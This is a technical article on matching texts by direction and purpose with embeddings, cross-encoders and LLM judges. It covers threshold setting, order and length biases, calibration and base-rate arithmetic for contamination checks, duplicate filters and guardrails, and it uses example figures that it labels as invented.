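The retrained model was trained with paraphrases as wrong answers, and it lost less than two points on the ordinary version of the test. On a translation task, two of the eight models still ranked the right translation first about 95% of the time without retraining. So models can learn to follow instructions, but a developer shouldn't assume that a particular model does.

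The same thing could happen in a guardrail whose database holds both past prompts and policy rules. A search instructed to find the rule that applies to a new prompt might return a similar past prompt first. Based on the table, a simple remedy might be to pass several results to the next stage instead of only the top one.

Maheshwari, Mysore and Zamani (2026), in *Can Instructed Retrieval Models Really Support Exploration?*, found a similar weakness in searches for related research papers. Experts had judged whether papers resembled a given paper in background, method or results. The researchers scored how well each ranking changed when the instruction named a different aspect, with 0 meaning no change and 100 the maximum. The experts' judgments scored 25.3, but the embedding model GritLM-7B scored only 2.0 and GPT-4o only 1.0. Newer models may do better.

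Giving GritLM-7B only the sentences about the relevant aspect raised its score to 5.9, but overall search quality fell. This fits with AspectSim, where extracting the relevant text worked better than asking for a score directly.

### A judge that reads both texts

A cross-encoder takes both texts as a single input and produces one score. Each word in one text can affect how the model processes the words in the other, which is impossible when an embedding model processes the texts separately. A cross-encoder is slower because it has to run again for every pair, while a developer can compute a million embeddings once and reuse them.

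A cross-encoder's score can change when the two texts swap places, so it can learn a directional relation. But like boxes and separate projections, it needs training pairs whose label depends on the order.

Entailment models do get that training. They read two statements in order and estimate whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Tasks aren't true or false, so the developer has to turn them into statements. For example, "This program flattens lists of any depth" implies "This program flattens lists nested one level deep", but not the reverse. The contradiction label might also distinguish "withhold the drug" from "administer the drug". However, the entailment model that Frias tried on rewritten instructions did well on one set of texts but little better than chance on another.

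A language model can take more detailed directions. For a contamination check, the developer can tell it which task comes from the training data, ask whether learning that task is enough to solve the test task, and then ask the reverse. For a guardrail, the developer can supply the policy and the user's request. This doesn't help if the decision depends on a permission that none of the texts mention, as in Xiao's example of the colleague's contact details.

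The first stage, like a guardrail's fast first layer, should miss as few true matches as possible. The judge then decides on direction and purpose. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI for topics such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers with high recall, rather than a similarity search, pick out relevant content, and a model called Safety Reasoner then reviews it against a detailed list of categories.

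### The cost for a million candidates

Suppose a tool has to check one million candidates, each against its closest reference item. Embedding a candidate costs $0.00001, and judging a pair costs $0.01 and takes two seconds. (These prices are made up, and real ones vary widely.)

| | Judge everything | Pass on 1% | Pass on 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs judged | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Embedding cost | none | $10 | $10 |
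| Judging cost | $10,000 | $100 | $10 |
| Judging time, one at a time | 23 days | 5.6 hours | 33 minutes |

Passing only 0.1% of the pairs to the judge reduces the total cost from $10,000 to $20, but it also limits how many matches the tool can find. If 2,000 of the million candidate pairs truly match, even a perfect judge will miss at least half of them, because it receives only 1,000 pairs.

Suppose there are only 500 true matches, and 400 of them are among the 1,000 pairs passed on. If the judge accepts 90% of the true matches and wrongly accepts 5% of the other pairs, the tool finds 360 matches, or 72% of the total, and adds 30 false ones. The search missed 100 matches and the judge rejected 40, so improving the search could recover more matches than improving the judge.

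Passing 1% of pairs to the judge costs only $90 more. If the search then includes 480 of the 500 matches, the judge finds 432. But it also receives 9,520 pairs that don't match, and at the same error rate it wrongly accepts 476, so more than half of the pairs it accepts would be false matches. The error rate may be lower on these extra pairs, because less similar texts are easier to reject, but false matches can still limit the size of the shortlist well before price does.

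Even 0.1% can be too many when the collection is very large. For Spiesberger and colleagues, it came to about 350,000 chunks per benchmark problem, which would cost $3,500 to judge at one cent each.

### The judge's own errors

A judge can be wrong even when it has the right information. The contamination judge missed about three in ten CodeForces pairs in which the training task covered the test task. In an example from Song and colleagues, an untrained Qwen3-8B had to rate how similar a snowboarder jumping over a hill was to a man doing a flip "on a huge snowy mountain" in terms of the person's connection with the ground. The model took "on" literally and rated the pair 1, but the correct rating was 4 because both people are in the air.

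OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports F1 scores of about 83% and 79–80% on two public moderation datasets for its open models, which take a written policy as input. F1 combines precision and recall. If the two are equal, an F1 of 80% means that a fifth of the flags are wrong and that the model misses a fifth of the harmful texts. OpenAI notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better. A developer with that much data may not need a general language model as the judge.

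Judges are also sensitive to order. Researchers usually measure this by asking which of two answers is better and then swapping the answers:

- *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each. When the judges had to choose one, swapping the summaries reversed between 24% of verdicts (for GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (for DeepSeek-V3.1).
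- In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset, and GPT-4o-mini on 78.7% in another.
- *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost no effect of position for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but a strong preference for the second answer in Claude Haiku 4.5.

These rates may overstate the problem for a matching tool. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), order matters mostly when the two texts are close in quality, which makes the choice hard. Choosing the better answer is also a different task from deciding whether one text covers another, and there seem to be no published measurements of order effects for decisions about coverage. But a second-stage judge gets the pairs that a fast search couldn't settle, so many of them will be hard.

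In a preference test, the right answer stays the same after the swap, but in a matching tool the developer has to separate a text's role from its position. The verdict should stay the same if only the reading order changes and each text keeps its label, "training task" or "test task". Swapping the labels too changes the question, and for the two flattening tasks the answer should change.

Judging every pair in both orders doubles the cost, from $10 to $20 in the example with 1,000 pairs. The tool can send pairs with conflicting verdicts to a person. Another option is to estimate each judge's bias toward a position and correct for it, which improved predictions of new judgments on all four datasets in *OSCAR* (2026).

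The order of the rules can also matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested judges that score answers against a list of criteria. Even for the judge with the least average bias, switching from one fixed order to a balanced mix of orders changed the top-ranked answer 21–38% of the time. A guardrail that gives its judge a long policy could have the same problem, and shuffling the rules between runs would show it.

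Some judges also refuse to answer. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* reports refusals mainly on questions about criminal law. A safety tool will send its judge much worse material, so it should pass refused pairs to a person instead of recording them as "no match".

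## Testing a matcher and setting its threshold

A matcher can have high overall accuracy and still get one direction wrong almost every time, if the test contains few pairs where direction matters. A useful test includes enough of those pairs, counts errors separately for each direction, and checks whether text length alone could have produced the result. The developer can then choose a threshold, which applies only to the encoder and kind of data tested.

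### Building the ordered pairs

For a contamination check, the procedure could go like this:

1. Collect four kinds of text pair: equal (the same task in different words), part-whole (an exercise and a tutorial that includes it), general-specific (flattening lists of any depth and flattening them one level) and same-topic (two list exercises, neither of which solves the other).
2. Enter every pair twice, so that each text is the candidate once and the reference once. If the encoder uses different labels for queries and documents, attach them to the roles and embed both texts again after the swap.
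3. Have two people label each entry by asking whether learning the candidate is enough to solve the reference. Set aside the entries they disagree on.
4. Vary the lengths within each kind. In particular, include general tasks with short descriptions and specific tasks with long ones.
5. Choose the threshold on half of the data and report errors on the other half. Both orders of a pair, and all pairs made from one template, should stay in the same half.

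The same-topic pairs should include some that differ by a single decisive word. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may" to "may very well" in a long sentence about research grants gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

### An invented test with 200 entries

Suppose a developer has 100 text pairs, which make 200 entries, and compares three matchers. The first uses cosine with a threshold. The second also requires the candidate to be at least two-thirds as long as the reference. The third uses a trained directed score. All the numbers are invented, and the last three columns show how many entries each matcher gets right.

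| Kind of entry | Should match? | Entries | Cosine | Cosine and length | Directed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Yes | 60 | 56 | 52 | 54 |
| Candidate is the whole, reference the part | Yes | 10 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Candidate is the part, reference the whole | No | 10 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Candidate is general, reference specific | Yes | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Candidate is specific, reference general | No | 10 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
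| Same topic only | No | 100 | 96 | 97 | 93 |
| Total | | 200 | 172 (86%) | 176 (88%) | 180 (90%) |

Cosine is right 86% of the time, but it wrongly matches 16 of the 20 entries where only the reference covers the candidate. Adding 800 easy, unrelated entries would raise its accuracy to 97% without correcting any of those errors.

The directed score looks only slightly better overall. On the part-whole entries, it and the simple length rule both get 17 of 20 right. Its advantage is on the general-specific entries, where it gets 16 of 20 right and the length rule gets 10. Those 20 entries come from only ten text pairs, so chance could explain much of the difference. With 100 text pairs, a score that is right 80% of the time in one direction would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

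The developer should also split each row by length ratio, for example into candidates less than half as long as the reference, more than twice as long, and in between. If the directed score fails mainly when the general task has the shorter description, it has probably learned to favour long texts.

### Checking whether length explains the result

Length can be a surprisingly strong baseline. Yoda, Tsukagoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Sentence Representations via Gaussian Embedding*, trained a directed score on sentence pairs where one sentence entails the other. They then tested how often it identified the entailing sentence, and compared it with a rule that always picks the longer one:

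| Method | SNLI | MNLI | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the longer sentence | 92.6% | 82.6% | 69.1% |
| Directed score, trained without reversed pairs | 64.8% | 61.1% | 60.1% |
| Directed score, trained with reversed pairs as wrong examples | 97.6% | 92.6% | 87.8% |

The score's 97.6% accuracy on SNLI is only five points above the length rule's. The 19-point gain on SICK is better evidence that the score uses meaning.

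A stricter test removes the length difference. *Learning Probabilistic Sentence Representations from Paraphrases* (2020) used only the 120 entailing pairs in the SNLI test set whose sentences were equally long. Its best models got the direction right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

For single words, the baseline to beat may be word frequency. *Embedding Words as Distributions with a Bayesian Skip-gram Model* (2017) tested the rule that the rarer word entails the more common one, as "kiwi" entails "fruit". No learned score beat this rule on one dataset, but on another the rule was barely better than chance. The developer therefore has to test the rule on the same word pairs as the score.

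Getting the direction right is also different from finding related pairs. Huang and colleagues, who trained separate projections for source and target, measure the two separately. For direction they use the gap D(x,y) − D(y,x), which is negative when the divergence favours the labelled order. In Yoda's results, the version trained on reversed pairs was 97.6% accurate on direction but only 69.3% accurate at telling entailing pairs from other pairs in SNLI. A version trained on contradictions instead reached 77.6% on the SNLI task but only 64.6% on direction. Training on both gave 76.6% on the SNLI task and 97.4% on direction.

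*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) describes a check that needs no new labels. An earlier analysis had suggested that comments by conservatives on one Reddit forum became more alike after late 2022, relative to comments by liberals on another. Liu and Shu replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length and repeated the analysis. This removed any link to the original comment's topic, date and author, but the replacements still reproduced 81% of the effect.

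A developer can check whether a directed score is mostly measuring length by replacing both texts in each one-way pair with unrelated texts of the same lengths. Neither replacement covers the other, so the score should favour the original direction only about half the time. If it favours that direction for 85% of the real pairs and 80% of the replacement pairs, it is mostly measuring length.

Length can affect ordinary cosine too. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to several lengths. With the encoder BGE, the average cosine between comments was 0.452 when they kept the first 10 words and 0.612 when they kept the first 150. With another encoder, mpnet, the average stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 at every length they tried.

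Researchers disagree about the cause. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) suggests that effects blamed on length may come from averaging the tokens of a text whose meaning changes as it goes on. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no component of its embeddings correlated strongly enough with length to change cosine similarity much. A developer can repeat the truncation test with little work to see whether their own encoder has the problem.

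### Why 0.8 means different things

*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) scored the same 1,379 sentence pairs with six common encoders. People had rated 24.5% of the pairs at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A cosine threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another. Of the pairs accepted with the first encoder, 73.4% had a human rating of at least 0.8, compared with 29.0% for the second.

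The encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, so they differed mainly in where their scores fell. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026) found a similar pattern on 18,785 pairs of idioms. The rankings from its two encoders had a correlation of 0.784, but the same threshold kept very different numbers of pairs. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each model for this reason, and reports a 1.73-fold spread.

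Some encoders also produce cosines in only a narrow range. According to *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, cosines between related texts typically fall within a range only 0.05 to 0.10 wide, even when the texts express opposite opinions. In one example, an answer beginning "Maybe" had cosines between 0.812 and 0.895 with the five statements on a rating scale. Moving a threshold by 0.02 would cross about a quarter of that range. Using separate modes for queries and documents widened the typical range to about 0.15 in that study. This leaves more room for a threshold, but the threshold must be set again.

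The survey study also stretches each list of scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This helps it pick the best statement, but a matching tool shouldn't apply a threshold to the stretched scores, because the top result always gets a 1, even if nothing in the collection is relevant.

To solve this, Tacheny fits a separate curve for each encoder that converts its cosines to human ratings. After this calibration, a threshold of 0.8 had a precision of 79–86% with all six encoders. The curves gave values that were too low on two datasets that people had rated under different instructions. Because the curves always rise with the cosine, they can't correct a wrong ranking. The calibrated score is also still symmetric.

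### When the scaling is arbitrary

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) reports a more basic problem in some recommendation models. These models learn one list of numbers for each user and one for each item. They predict how much a user will like an item by taking the inner product of the two lists.

Suppose two items have the embeddings (1, 2) and (1, −2), and a user has (4, 1). The predictions are 4×1 + 1×2 = 6 and 4×1 − 1×2 = 2. Now multiply the first number of every item by 4 and divide the first number of every user by 4. The items become (4, 2) and (4, −2), the user becomes (1, 1), and the predictions are still 6 and 2. But the cosine between the items has changed:

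before: (1×1 − 2×2) / (√5 × √5) = −0.6

after: (4×4 − 2×2) / (√20 × √20) = 0.6

If the two versions score equally well in training, the cosine is arbitrary. Steck and colleagues proved that this happens with one common training objective, which penalises only the size of the predictions. In an extreme case, a permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. A second common objective penalises the user and item embeddings separately, and the resulting cosines are unique.

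The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, but they didn't test any. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that embeddings can't be freely rescaled if training keeps them all at length 1, because stretching one coordinate would generally change their lengths. Many modern text encoders, including those from Sentence Transformers, are trained this way. Bouhsine accepts that the warning still applies to models trained without this constraint, and that scaling their embeddings to length 1 afterwards doesn't help.

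For most text-matching tools, arbitrary rescaling is probably not the main concern. But even when training determines the cosine, the same value can mean different things in different models. Among Tacheny's six widely used text encoders, a cosine of about 0.8 corresponded to an average human rating of 0.76 with one and 0.19 with another. Tacheny points to training choices, such as a setting called the temperature, as part of the reason.

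### When true matches are rare

Duplicates of any one benchmark question are rare in training data. Using the rate that Spiesberger and colleagues estimated for MBPP, suppose 4 of 10,000 items are true duplicates. Suppose also that the judge wrongly accepts 5.5% of the others, the highest rate in their hand-labelled check. Then

false matches = 0.055 × 9,996 ≈ 550

Even if the judge finds all four duplicates, fewer than 1% of its matches are correct.

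Running a search first greatly reduces the number of wrong acceptances. If the tool passes on only the ten items closest to the question, and four of them are duplicates, only six wrong candidates reach the judge. At the same 5.5% error rate, it wrongly accepts 0.33 of them on average. The real rate may be higher for these candidates, because the search keeps the wrong ones that most resemble the question. The rate may be lower than 5.5% for obviously unrelated texts, so the figure of 550 is closer to a worst case.

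The same arithmetic applies to the study's trained CodeForces filter, which had 97% precision in a test where a quarter of the pairs were duplicates. The filter found 107 of the 128 duplicates and wrongly flagged 3 of the 384 other pairs, or 0.78%. At those rates, 10,000 items with 4 duplicates would produce about 78 false matches and 3.3 true ones, a precision of 4%.

A test report should therefore give the miss rate, the false-match rate, and the precision calculated for the share of true matches expected in use. For half of the matches to be correct in this example, the filter could wrongly accept only about 4 in 10,000 items. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 7,500 non-matching pairs with no false matches.

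### Choosing a threshold from the costs

The cheapest threshold depends on how bad each error is. Suppose a guardrail receives 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and count each false alarm as a cost of 1. These numbers are invented too:

| Threshold | Harmful prompts missed | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 20 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5 | 600 | 700 | 1,100 |
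| 0.80 | 15 | 150 | 450 | 1,650 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 20 | 820 | 4,020 |

At a cost of 20 per miss, 0.80 is the best of the three. At 100 per miss, it is 0.70. If the tool can give a reliable probability p that a pair is a true match, the developer can calculate the cutoff directly. Declaring a match is cheaper on average when

p > cost of a false match / (cost of a false match + cost of a miss)

If missing a true match is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is a match probability of 1/21, or about 5%. A raw cosine is not a match probability, and neither is Tacheny's calibrated score, which estimates a human rating. To convert scores into match probabilities, the developer has to fit a curve to labelled matches and non-matches from the tool's own data, weighted to reflect how common true matches are in use.

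An error can also do more harm in one direction than in the other. In near-duplicate filtering, deleting a full article loses more text than deleting an excerpt from it, and counting lost words instead of wrong decisions would measure that difference.

A threshold also needs retesting whenever the encoder, the chunk length or the kind of text changes. A good test holds out whole templates and at least one whole domain. Holding out random examples isn't enough, because they share templates with the examples used to set the threshold. DonkeyRail's stricter threshold, for example, gave no false alerts on the replies used to set it but many on replies with new templates.

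### Signs of trouble in production

After launch, the developer can rerun a sample of logged pairs with the query and document roles swapped. If a score meant to be directional hardly ever changes, the software may have dropped the role labels, or the encoder may never have had separate modes for the two roles. If the score changes but nearly always favours the longer text, it may reflect length.

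When human reviewers overturn a match, they can record which text covers the other. If many of the rejected matches in a contamination check pair a test task with an easier training task of the same kind, the tool doesn't account for direction. The equivalent sign in a near-duplicate filter is that many of the deleted documents are much longer than the ones it kept. A sudden change in the number of matches is harder to interpret, since it could come from a new encoder or from users writing longer prompts. Plotting average text length next to the match rate helps to separate these two causes.

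A log of flagged items doesn't include missed matches, and a random sample of unflagged items will contain very few of them. Reviewers can check pairs just below the threshold, but this won't reveal matches with very low scores. The developer can also run a fixed set of labelled pairs through the live system every day, in both orders, and raise an alarm when the results for either order get worse.
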